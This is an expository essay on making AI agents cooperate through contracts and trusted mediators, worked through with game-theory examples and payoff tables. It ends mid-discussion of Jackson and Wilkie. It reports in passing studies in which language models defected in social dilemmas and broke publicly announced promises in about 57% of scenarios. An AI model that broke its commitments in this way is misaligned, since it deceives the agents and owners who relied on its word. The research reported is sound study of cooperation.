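# Contracts and Trusted Mediators as Ways to Make AI Agents Cooperate

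## Social dilemmas, mediators and contracts: the basic ideas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by refusing to cooperate, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Game theorists have studied such situations since about 1950. They now arise among AI agents too, because agents working for different owners may buy services from one another, share resources or divide up a job, and each owner wants its own agent to do best. Contracts and mediators can make cooperation the better choice for each agent without changing what the agents want. A contract makes payments between the agents depend on what each one does. A mediator is a trusted third party that acts for any agent that chooses to let it.

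If agents will not cooperate for moral reasons, which change to the rules would give them a reason to cooperate, and when is a contract the better change? One could instead prompt or train agents to be considerate. But Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the operator of an open marketplace for agents cannot count on every owner using the considerate prompt, or on its effect lasting once owners start to favour the agents that earn most. Tewolde calls contracts, mediators and similar devices "morality-agnostic" because they can give even an agent that cares only about its own payoff a reason to cooperate.

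### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of a prosecutor who tempts two prisoners to inform on each other.

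Call the players Row and Column. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. (Another way to read these numbers: cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.)

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so Row does not have to guess what Column will do. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

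Defection here is a *dominant action*, meaning it is best whatever the others do. A *weakly dominant* action can tie with an alternative in some cases, but it is never worse and sometimes better.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual defection is one, because if Row alone switched to cooperating, Row's payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because Row alone could switch to defecting and raise its payoff from 2 to 3. Dominance is a stronger condition, because a dominant action is best whatever the others do, while an equilibrium strategy is only guaranteed to be best if the others play theirs. A device that makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium may therefore leave mutual defection as an equilibrium too.

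A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point the game could reach, so the two concepts differ only in games with stages. Suppose that before a prisoner's dilemma starts, Row can offer Column a binding agreement that both will cooperate, and Column can accept or refuse. Column plans to refuse, Row expects this and makes no offer, and both defect. This is a Nash equilibrium because Row would gain nothing by making an offer, and Column would gain nothing by changing the plan while no offer comes. But if Row did make the offer, Column would get 2 by accepting and 1 by refusing. The plan to refuse is therefore an empty threat, and subgame perfection rules it out. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), a study of contracts between learning agents, uses subgame perfection for this reason.

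The *surplus* is the total gain from everyone cooperating instead of everyone defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 4 minus 2, or 2. An arrangement is *individually rational* if it leaves each player at least as well off as refusing to take part. A player who refuses still has the base game, the dilemma with no device added, which is worth 1 to each player. A deal that gives the players 2 each is therefore individually rational, and one that gives them 3 and 1 just barely is. A deal that gives them 3.5 and 0.5 is not, although the total is still 4.

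### Three more dilemmas

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case, and a device that works there might fail with more players, more choices or asymmetric roles. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares cooperation devices on language models, therefore also uses three other games. The table gives the payoffs for all four.

| Game | Choices | All cooperate | All defect | Otherwise | Surplus |
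|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Lone defector 3, lone cooperator 0 | 2 |
| Public goods, three players | Contribute 1 unit or keep it | 1.5 each | 1 each | One keeps: 2 for that player, 1 for each contributor. Two keep: 1.5 each, 0.5 for the contributor | 1.5 |
| Trust game | Investor: invest 4 more or not. Trustee: share or keep | 10, 10 | 4, 4 | Invest and keep: investor 0, trustee 20. Not invest and share: investor 6, trustee 2 | 12 |
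| Traveler's dilemma | Price of 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | Cheaper seller: the lower price plus 2. Dearer seller: the lower price minus 2 | 6 |

In a three-player public goods game, each player has 1 unit and may put it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.5, and all three players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) gives the general payoff as (e − c) + αC/N, where e is what a player starts with, c is what that player contributes, C is the sum of all contributions, N is the number of players and α is the growth factor. With α = 1.5 and N = 3, a contributed unit returns 0.5 to the player who contributed it. Contributing therefore loses a player half a unit whatever the others do, so keeping the unit is the dominant strategy, even though the group as a whole gets back 1.5 for each unit contributed.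 Any α between 1 and N produces the same conflict between individual and group interest.

The trust game has two unequal roles. The investor has already entrusted 1 to the trustee and decides whether to entrust another 4. The trustee's business multiplies whatever it holds by four, and the trustee either splits the proceeds equally or keeps them, without knowing which choice the investor made. Keeping is dominant for the trustee, who gets 20 rather than 10 if the investor invests and 4 rather than 2 if not. The investor has no dominant action, because investing is better if the trustee shares (10 against 6) and worse if the trustee keeps the proceeds (0 against 4). But an investor who knows the payoffs and takes the trustee to be rational expects the trustee to keep the proceeds, and so does not invest. Once the investor has put in the extra 4, the total is 20 whether or not the trustee shares.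 Sharing matters because the investor will not invest without expecting it.

The traveler's dilemma takes more steps to solve. Two sellers each name a whole-number price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If the rival asks 5, asking 4 earns 6 and asking 5 earns 5. If the rival asks 4, asking 4 earns 4 and asking 5 earns 2. If the rival asks 3 or 2, asking 4 and asking 5 earn the same. So 4 weakly dominates 5, and a rational seller rules out 5. Once both sellers have done that, 3 dominates 4 in the same way, and then 2 dominates 3. Both sellers end up asking 2 and earning 2, although each would have earned 5 if both had asked 5.

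That argument is weaker than the one in the prisoner's dilemma. A price of 2 is not dominant from the start, since the best reply to a rival who asks 5 is 4. To conclude that both sellers will ask 2, we must assume that each is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

### What language models do

Language models need not play as the theory predicts, but the 2025 models that Tewolde and colleagues tested on these four games defected nearly every time. This is the main reason to study contracts and mediators for AI. The researchers had told each model to maximise its own points, so the finding doesn't show how models play without that instruction. Framing also seems to matter a good deal. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which puts the games into high-stakes stories, reports that both models cooperated in 47% of its prisoner's dilemmas, so more than half of the pairs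 failed to reach the outcome that both prefer to mutual defection.

Better reasoning does not obviously help models cooperate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven identical models play a repeated public goods game in which each player received 20 tokens per round and the players could punish and reward one another. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. These models are now old, and the game differs from the one-shot version above, but the result is consistent with the idea that a player who reasons correctly through the free-rider argument will free-ride.

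### Devices that leave defection dominant

Letting the agents talk first is the simplest remedy, but it does not remove the incentive to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that talk helps when players lack information, and in this game they lack none. Suppose Column promises to cooperate. If Row believes the promise, Row expects 3 from defecting and 2 from cooperating. If Row does not believe it, Row expects 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. Defection is still dominant because the promise changes no payoffs.

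Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured how often language models break promises that nothing enforces. They tested nine models on six one-shot games, telling each model what every player, including itself, had publicly announced and then letting it choose its move in private. On average, the models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with two possible actions, they took individually profitable departures more than 70% of the time. In some of the games, a player can gain by breaking its word without harming the group, so not every departure came at the others' expense. The researchers also assigned the promises instead of letting the models make them. Shi and colleagues expect that models would break their own promises too, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A model free to choose its announcement might pick one it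 was going to keep.

In what game theorists call Stackelberg leadership, one player makes a binding commitment to a move, and the other sees that commitment before moving. If Row is the one who commits, Column defects either way, because defecting earns it 3 instead of 2 when Row cooperates and 1 instead of 0 when Row defects. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) concludes more generally that no unconditional commitment by a single player leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

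A *conditional* commitment removes the dilemma. If Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates, Column gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. This is hard to arrange in practice because Row's move has to depend on a choice that Column makes at the same moment, and the known ways of doing this require agents to reveal their strategies or even their source code.

If each player can make binding promises of payment alone, a player can use one to get a better outcome for itself while lowering the total. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a version of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. If the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2, the best total available. If the second swerves and the first goes straight, the first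 gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both swerve, both get 0, and if they crash, each loses 10. The first driver now promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second does not. This makes going straight the first driver's best choice whatever the second does, so the second has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

A trusted third party that only gives advice does not help either. Told to cooperate, Row still compares 2 with 3 and 0 with 1, and defects. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, give an example of what a third party can achieve by acting instead of advising. Ten jobs, each with its own selfish owner, must each run on one of two machines. The good machine delays nobody unless all ten jobs use it, and then it delays each by 1. The bad machine always delays each job by slightly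 more than 1. The total delay is lowest, at just over 1, when exactly one job uses the bad machine. No adviser can bring this about, because that job's owner is always better off switching to the good machine. All ten jobs therefore use the good machine, and the total delay is 10. A third party can achieve the lowest total delay if it places the jobs itself, picks at random which one goes to the bad machine, and does so only if all ten owners have let it choose for them.

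### Mediators and contracts

That third party is a mediator: it chooses actions for the players who delegate to it, by a rule announced in advance. To delegate is to hand one's move in the game to the mediator. Nobody has to do so, and a player who declines simply plays for itself. What gives the mediator its power is that its choice for one player can depend on who else has delegated. In the prisoner's dilemma the rule might be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Tewolde's everyday case is a navigation system to which drivers leave the choice of route, and which can take into account the traffic that its other users will create. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, studied mediators for routing, which act for the agents that give them the right of play. (The comparison is exact only for drivers who really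 do leave the choice to the system. For a driver who glances at the suggested route and then picks another, the system is back to giving advice.)

A contract is an agreement on payments between the players that depend on their actions or on the outcome and add up to zero, so whatever one player pays, another receives. In Christoffersen and colleagues' version, one agent proposes the contract and any other agent can veto it, so no agent can impose a one-sided contract on the others. The contract changes the agents' rewards but leaves them free to do anything they could do before. For example, roommates might agree that whoever leaves a mess pays for the next cleaning, which they would otherwise split. Christoffersen and colleagues assume that the payments always go through, so agents in their model cannot break a contract. A contract also requires something the agents can pay each other in.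 Tewolde and colleagues note that this is often missing, as when an object means much more to its owner than it would to whoever received it. A mediator doesn't need a means of payment, because it acts for the agents and leaves their payoffs unchanged.

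## How a mediator makes cooperation rational

### Delegation in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Row and Column can delegate to the mediator just described, which cooperates for both if both delegate and defects for one who delegates alone. Each player now has three choices instead of two (Row's payoff comes first):

| Row's choice | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
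| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells at the top left are the base game. The mediator defects for a player who delegates alone, so delegating gives Row the same payoff as defecting when Column cooperates (3) or defects (1). If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating without delegating is worse for Row than defecting in every column. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant for Row and, because the game is symmetric, for Column too, so both delegate and get 2 each.

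Every cell in the new row and column repeats a cell of the base game, so the mediator adds no new payoffs. But a player can now make its cooperation conditional on the other's, because the mediator makes both moves itself once it knows who has delegated.

Whether a mediator makes cooperation rational depends on what it does when only one player delegates. One sample prompt from Tewolde and colleagues describes a mediator that cooperates no matter how many players delegate, so delegating to it is the same as cooperating. Against a player who delegates, defecting earns 3 and delegating earns 2, so defection is dominant again.

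Even under the good rule, mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium. If Column defects, Row gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to switch. But this equilibrium is fragile, because Row does better by delegating if it thinks there is any chance that Column will delegate. If that probability is p, delegating raises Row's expected payoff by p, since Row gains 1 when Column delegates and loses nothing otherwise.

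### The general argument

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version for any game in which the players each move once, at the same time. Their proof uses a Nash equilibrium of the base game and another outcome that gives every player more. In a social dilemma, these would be universal defection and universal cooperation. The mediator plays the better outcome if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the equilibrium actions for the players who did delegate.

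In this version, the players design the mediator themselves. Each player proposes a rule, everyone marks the proposals they approve of, and the rule with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. Each player then decides whether to delegate or to move for itself. The players vote on a single mediator because having several would create a coordination problem. If Row delegated to one of two identical mediators and Column delegated to the other, each mediator would have only one delegator and would defect.

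Suppose every player proposes the mediator described above, approves only that proposal, delegates if it wins, and plays the equilibrium action if any other proposal wins. We can check that this plan is a subgame perfect equilibrium by working backwards from the end.

- If some other rule has won, everyone else plays the equilibrium actions. By the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a player can then do no better than to play its own. Delegating alone doesn't help, because the winning mediator could only pick some action for that one player.
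- If the right rule has won, everyone else delegates. A player who stays out meets the equilibrium actions from all the others and gets at most its equilibrium payoff. A player who delegates gets the better outcome.
- At the vote, only the right rule leads to the better outcome, so each player approves that rule and no other. For the same reason each player proposes it.

The better outcome can be one that rational players could not reach in the base game. In the traveler's dilemma, two rational sellers would never ask 5 without a mediator, but with this one they each earn 5 instead of 2. In the trust game, the mediator raises the payoffs from 4 each to 10 each.

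The argument requires every player to gain from cooperation. Suppose that in a different dilemma, universal defection gives Row and Column 1 each, while universal cooperation gives Row 5 and Column 0.5. Cooperation would raise the total from 2 to 5.5, but Column would not use the mediator, and a mediator that only chooses actions cannot transfer part of Row's gain to Column.

Tewolde and colleagues also point out that universal defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium. If all the players expect one another to defect whichever rule wins, none of them gains by delegating alone. Subgame perfection cannot rule this out, because defecting is a best reply to defectors and not an empty threat. Still, under the rule above, delegating weakly dominates defecting, because it gives a better result if everyone else delegates and the same result otherwise. So once the right rule has won, a player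 sticks to defection only if it is certain that somebody else will not delegate. The theorem shows that cooperation is a possible result of rational play, and the dominance argument gives some reason to expect it.

### The price of all or nothing

The three-player public goods game shows why the mediator has to give up on cooperation when one player stays out. The table compares a lenient mediator with a strict one, assuming that a player who stays out keeps its unit.

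| Players who delegate | Mediator contributes for two or three | Mediator contributes only for three |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.5 each | 1.5 each |
| Two | Delegators 1 each, outsider 2 | 1 each |

Under the lenient rule, the third player earns 2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. Under the strict rule, it earns only 1 by staying out, so it joins. The third player has no reason to join under any rule that has the mediator keep contributing for the other two without it.

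This makes cooperation depend on every player delegating. If one player stays out by mistake, as an experiment, or because it doesn't know about the mediator, the others lose the benefit. If ten players each delegate independently with probability 0.9, all ten delegate only about 35% of the time.

With the payoffs in the table, the two delegators lose nothing from the punishment, because two contributed units grow to 3, which gives each player 1 back, the same as keeping its unit. This is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. In general, m contributors get back mα/N each, where α is the growth factor and N the number of players, and contributing together is worthwhile whenever that is more than 1. With ten players and a growth factor of 2, nine delegators would get 1.8 each by contributing without the tenth. The strict rule leaves them with 1 each, so they lose 0.8 each when the tenth player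 is punished.

This is the main objection to punishing mediators in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). The paper's example is a booking platform that punishes a diner for choosing his own restaurant by sending all its users there. The paper instead proposes a mediator that never leaves a delegator worse off.

### Groups that deviate together

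In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone. Agents that can talk to each other might also leave a mediator in groups, and the founding work on mediators is mostly about preventing that. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, start from the *strong equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no group of any size can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. Few games have one. The prisoner's dilemma has none, because a player who cooperates always gains by switching to defection, and both players gain by leaving mutual defection together. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore ask which games acquire a strong equilibrium once the players can delegate to a mediator.

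In the prisoner's dilemma with the mediator above, neither player gains by leaving alone, and the two cannot both gain by leaving together because no outcome gives both of them more than 2. Leaving doesn't help any player or group in the public goods game under the strict rule either. A player who leaves alone gets at most 1. If two leave together, the mediator keeps the third player's unit, and the two get 1 each if both or neither of them contribute. If only one contributes, that one gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5, the same as before. If all three leave, they cannot all get more than 1.5, because the total is never above 4.5.

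In their earlier work on routing, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove that in every *minimally fair* game, a mediator that sees the other players' moves can support the *max-min fair* outcome, the one that is best for the worst-off player, as a strong equilibrium. A game is minimally fair if all players have the same choices and any two players who make the same choice get the same payoff. This includes every symmetric game and some that aren't symmetric, such as jobs of different sizes competing for machines. The prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma are all minimally fair. The trust game isn't, because its players have different roles.

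Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies* defines a still stricter standard. Delegation is *group dominant* if no group of players can find a joint alternative that all its members prefer, whatever the players outside the group do. A player then doesn't need to assume anything about how rational the others are. Delegation by both players in the prisoner's dilemma meets this standard.

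The mediators in this literature achieve such results without being able to forbid any action, impose payments or force anyone to take part. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai et al., 2015) studies weaker mediators, which can only suggest actions. These can guide a large population to an approximate equilibrium of the base game, but in a large public goods game, that equilibrium is one where everyone keeps their money.

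### What the players know and what the mediator sees

So far the players have known the mediator's rule in advance. Suppose instead that the rule is secret, that Column has delegated, and that Row believes with probability r that the mediator cooperates for a lone delegator. By staying out and defecting, Row expects 3r + 1(1 − r), or 1 + 2r. Joining gives 2 if the mediator then cooperates for both. Row stays out if r is above one half. A threat works only on players who believe it, and publishing the rule is the easiest way to make them believe it. The cost is that anyone can search a published rule for mistakes, such as cooperating for a lone delegator, and exploit them. (Players must also trust the mediator to follow the rule it published, which is a separate problem.)

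Another design choice is how much the mediator sees. A *counting* mediator knows only how many players have delegated. The mediators of Tewolde and colleagues are of this type. An *observing* mediator also sees the actions of the players who stayed out, and can answer them. Counting is enough to make delegation weakly dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the trust game. Here is the trust game with a counting mediator that invests and shares if both players delegate, doesn't invest for an investor who delegates alone, and keeps for a trustee who delegates alone (the investor's payoff comes first):

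| Investor's choice | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps | Trustee delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 10, 10 | 0, 20 | 0, 20 |
| Do not invest | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Delegate | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 10, 10 |

Both players delegating is a Nash equilibrium, since either would drop from 10 to at most 4 by leaving. But delegating is not weakly dominant for the investor. If the trustee shares without delegating, the investor gets 6 by delegating and 10 by investing directly. If the mediator instead invests for a lone investor, an investor who delegates gets 0 when the trustee keeps the proceeds, but would have got 4 by not investing. A counting mediator must choose one action for a lone investor without knowing whether the trustee will share, so its choice is wrong in one of the two cases.

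A mediator that observes the trustee's action can invest if the trustee shares and not invest if the trustee keeps. This changes only one cell of the table. When the investor delegates and the trustee shares, the payoffs are now 10 and 10 instead of 6 and 2. Delegation is now weakly dominant for both players. It gives the investor the best available payoff in every column (10, 4 and 10). It also gives the trustee the best available payoff in each case, which is 20 if the investor invests, 4 if the investor doesn't, and 10 if the investor delegates.

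In two-player games, a counting mediator can make delegation group dominant only if each player has a weakly dominant action in the base game. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, but the trust game and the traveler's dilemma do not. With three or more players, meeting the condition is not enough. In the three-player public goods game with a growth factor of 2, keeping is dominant for each player individually. But if two players delegate and the third does not, the two would each get 4/3 by contributing together and only 1 from a mediator that keeps for them. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz conclude that the prisoner's dilemma is "in a sense, the only example" where a counting mediator can make delegation group dominant.

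Letting the mediator observe moves makes more games solvable, including the traveler's dilemma, where it can respond to a single player who doesn't delegate by undercutting that player's price. But everybody's moves must then pass through the mediator before taking effect, as they would through a network router, whereas any reliable party can count delegators. The mediator's rule is also much longer. For ten players with two actions each, a rule based only on the number of delegators needs ten entries, while one that responds to every combination of moves by players who don't delegate needs about 58,000.

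A subtler limitation shows up in the game of chicken. In Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's version, each driver gets 0 if both swerve, a lone swerver gets −1 while the other driver gets 1, and each gets −10 if they crash. For delegation to be dominant, the mediator must always make the best reply for its client, so it has to swerve if it sees the other driver going straight. Either driver can therefore get 1 against a driver who delegates by not delegating and going straight. Delegation can't be dominant for both drivers, because each would need to get at least 1 when both delegate, and no outcome gives both drivers 1. The mediator's ability to respond lets the other driver exploit its client. The mediator could threaten to crash instead, but then delegating would no longer be the best choice against a driver who goes straight regardless.

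A promise of payment can sometimes replace observation by the mediator. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz also consider a third party that commits to making payments with its own money, arranged so that it pays nothing if everyone does as intended. In the trust game with the counting mediator, the third party would only need to promise the investor 4 whenever the investor delegates and the trustee doesn't. Delegating would then give the investor 10 if the trustee shares and 8 if the trustee keeps, which is at least as good as acting alone. Since both players delegate, the third party pays nothing, though it must be able to pay in case the trustee acts irrationally. By combining such promises with an observing mediator, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz make the max-min fair outcome group dominant in every minimally fair game, with no payments when all players delegate.

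### Commitment without a shared mediator

Players can also delegate to different third parties. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer and the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant for the same reason that delegating was in the first table, and both spouses end up cooperating.

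This works because each lawyer responds to the other lawyer's type, not their move. Conditions on moves can be circular. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Likewise, if one player in the prisoner's dilemma commits to matching the other's move and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of moves is consistent with both commitments. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by requiring each device to specify one definite action for every device the other player might choose. Players can also use no device, in which case the other side's device can't respond to the move they make. In this respect the devices resemble counting mediators.

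Their theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many actions. Each such game has a set of voluntary commitment devices whose Nash equilibria yield every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. The classic "folk theorem" gives the same set of payoffs for players who meet repeatedly, so commitment can take the place of repetition.

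The theorem also covers cases that the argument of Tewolde and colleagues leaves out. Suppose two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that one gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, they get nothing. No single outcome gives both players more than 2, so a mediator of the earlier kind has no better outcome to play. But if a fair lottery decides who relinquishes, each player gets 5 on average. Kalai and colleagues use devices that run a lottery that neither player can rig. With a trusted mediator this would be simpler, since the mediator could toss a coin itself.

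Such a permissive result is little help in predicting the outcome, because the equilibria include mutual defection along with everything better. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, a draft marked as preliminary, proves that some commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. Xiong presents this as a sharp contrast to the folk theorem.

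These results all assume that the players know each other's payoffs, which seems unlikely for agents that belong to different owners. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the theorem to players with private information, but only for payoffs that give no player a reason to misrepresent what they know. That restriction can rule out efficient trade between a buyer and a seller with private valuations. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* relaxes the restriction by letting the devices also disclose private information if the other side's device is of a suitable type. It gives examples in which this makes efficient outcomes possible but unconditional disclosure does not.

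## How a contract makes cooperation rational

### A fine in the prisoner's dilemma

Where a mediator takes over the moves, a contract changes the payoffs. In the example that Christoffersen and colleagues give, a player who defects pays the other player 1.5. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into the following game (Row's payoff comes first):

| Row's choice | Column cooperates | Column defects |
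|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Defect | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A lone defector now pays the cooperator 1.5, which lowers the defector's payoff from 3 to 1.5 and raises the cooperator's from 0 to 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better by 0.5 either way, so it is now strictly dominant.

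Without the contract, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. A payment difference above 1 between cooperating and defecting therefore makes cooperation strictly dominant, and a difference below 1 leaves defection dominant. At exactly 1, both actions give a player the same payoff. Geffner and colleagues give an example in which each player promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating. All four outcomes are then Nash equilibria, including mutual cooperation, so a difference slightly above 1 is safer.

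The contract could instead pay cooperators 1.5, or pay them 0.75 and charge defectors 0.75. With two players, all three versions produce the same table, because whatever one player receives comes from the other. Two cooperators, for example, owe each other the same reward, so each still ends up with 2.

Suppose signing is voluntary and the contract takes effect only if both players sign. Otherwise, they play the base game and get 1 each. If Column refuses, Row gets 1 whether or not Row signs. If Column signs, Row gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. Signing is therefore weakly dominant for players who expect each other to choose dominant actions in the game that follows.

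### How large the payments must be

Tewolde and colleagues use contracts that assign a number to each action, the same for every player. A player collects that amount from the others in equal shares if the number is positive, and pays it to them in equal shares if the number is negative. A player's own action doesn't affect what it receives or owes because of the others' actions. So cooperation is strictly dominant if the number for cooperating exceeds the number for defecting by more than the most a player could gain by defecting without the contract, whatever the others do.

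In the three-player public goods game, a player gains 0.5 by keeping its unit, whatever the others do, so the difference in transfers between contributing and keeping has to exceed 0.5. Suppose anyone who keeps a unit pays a fine of 0.6, split between the other two players. A player who alone keeps its unit then gets 1.4, compared with 1.5 if it had contributed. The two contributors get 1.3 each, compared with 1 each under the strict mediator. Contributing is still best for the others even if one player keeps its unit by mistake. With N players and a growth factor of α, a contributed unit returns α/N to its owner, so the difference has to exceed 1 − α/N. For ten players and a growth factor of 2, that is 0.8.

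In the trust game, the trustee gains 10 by keeping the proceeds if the investor invests, and 2 if not. The investor gains at most 4 by not investing. If the contract sets the same payments for both players, the difference between the payments for cooperating and defecting has to exceed 10 to make the trustee share. That can penalize the investor disproportionately. With a fine of 11, an investor who doesn't invest while the trustee shares ends up with −5, although refusing lowers the trustee's payoff by only 8. A contract with separate terms for each role could fine only the trustee, because an investor who knows that the trustee will share already prefers to invest.

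In the traveler's dilemma, a seller can defect by asking any of the three prices below 5. The table lists what the seller gains by asking each of these instead of 5, for each price the rival might ask.

| Price asked instead of 5 | Rival asks 2 | Rival asks 3 | Rival asks 4 | Rival asks 5 | Payment difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | More than 3 |
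| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | More than 3 |

A flat fine of 4 on every price below 5 is therefore enough. A much smaller fine would make it an equilibrium for both sellers to ask 5. If the rival asks 5, a seller can gain only by asking 4, which earns 1 more, so a fine of 1.5 on that price alone removes the gain. But both sellers asking 2 would still be an equilibrium, since a seller whose rival asks 2 gets 2 by matching it and 0 by asking more.

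### The general argument

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts work in the same games as mediators do, those where some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium. Under their contract, a player who does its part in the better outcome receives an amount M from each of the other players.

Suppose a contract requires each of n players to pay M to every other player who does its part. If k of the others do their part, a player owes them Mk whatever it does itself, but it receives M(n − 1) only if it does its own part. Doing one's part is therefore strictly dominant if M(n − 1) is larger than the most that anyone could gain in the game by doing something else. A large enough M always exists because the game has finitely many outcomes. If everyone does their part, each player receives and pays M(n − 1), so the payoffs are exactly those of the cooperative outcome.

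The rest of the proof works backwards, as it did for the mediator, with signing in place of delegating. If all players have signed the right contract, each player's dominant strategy is to do its part. At the signing stage, a player who expects the others to sign also signs, because the contract gives it a better outcome than the equilibrium of the base game. The argument about votes and proposals is the same as before.

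Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium here as well, because a player who expects someone else to refuse gains nothing by signing. One missing signature does as much damage as one missing delegator did under the strict mediator. But the contract moves the coordination problem earlier, to the decision whether to sign, and once all the players have signed, no bad equilibrium remains.

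### What payments can do that a mediator cannot

A signed contract makes cooperation strictly dominant in all four games, so an agent that doubts the others will reason well doesn't need to guess what they will do. A counting mediator can also make cooperation stable in all four, but it can't make delegation weakly dominant in the trust game or, according to Tewolde and colleagues, in the traveler's dilemma.

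Contracts can also produce payoffs that the base game doesn't contain. Tewolde and colleagues give a small example in which Row chooses between two actions and Column between two others:

| Row's choice | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Second action | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Row gets 1 from the second action and 0 from the first, so it takes the second and Column gets nothing. A mediator can't improve on this. It can only choose among the four outcomes, or run a lottery over them, and none of them gives Row more than 1. Now suppose Column commits to pay Row 5 if Row takes its first action:

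| Row's choice | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 5, 5 | 5, −5 |
| Second action | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Row and Column both take the first action, and each gets 5. Because of the promise, Row gets five times the highest payoff it could get in the base game.

But the payment doesn't have to be 5, since any amount between 1 and 10 leaves both players at least as well off as before. Column keeps 8.9 if it pays 1.1 but only 0.1 if it pays 9.9. Both deals are individually rational, so the whole gain from cooperation is open to bargaining. A mediator that can only choose among the outcomes has much less room to favour one player.

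### When each player makes its own promises

So far the players have all signed one contract. Each could instead make its own binding promises of payment, which may seem simpler, and a well-known argument suggests this would work. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people whose actions harm or benefit one another should reach an efficient agreement by themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row's cooperation costs Row 1 and gives Column 2, so Column could pay Row anything between 1 and 2 for it and both would gain.

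Jackson and Wilkie found in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, published in a journal in 2005) that this reasoning can fail even when everyone knows all the payoffs and bargaining is free. In their model, the players simultaneously make binding promises of the form "if these actions are played, I will pay you this much". Everyone sees the promises before the players choose their actions, and a player can't refuse a payment.

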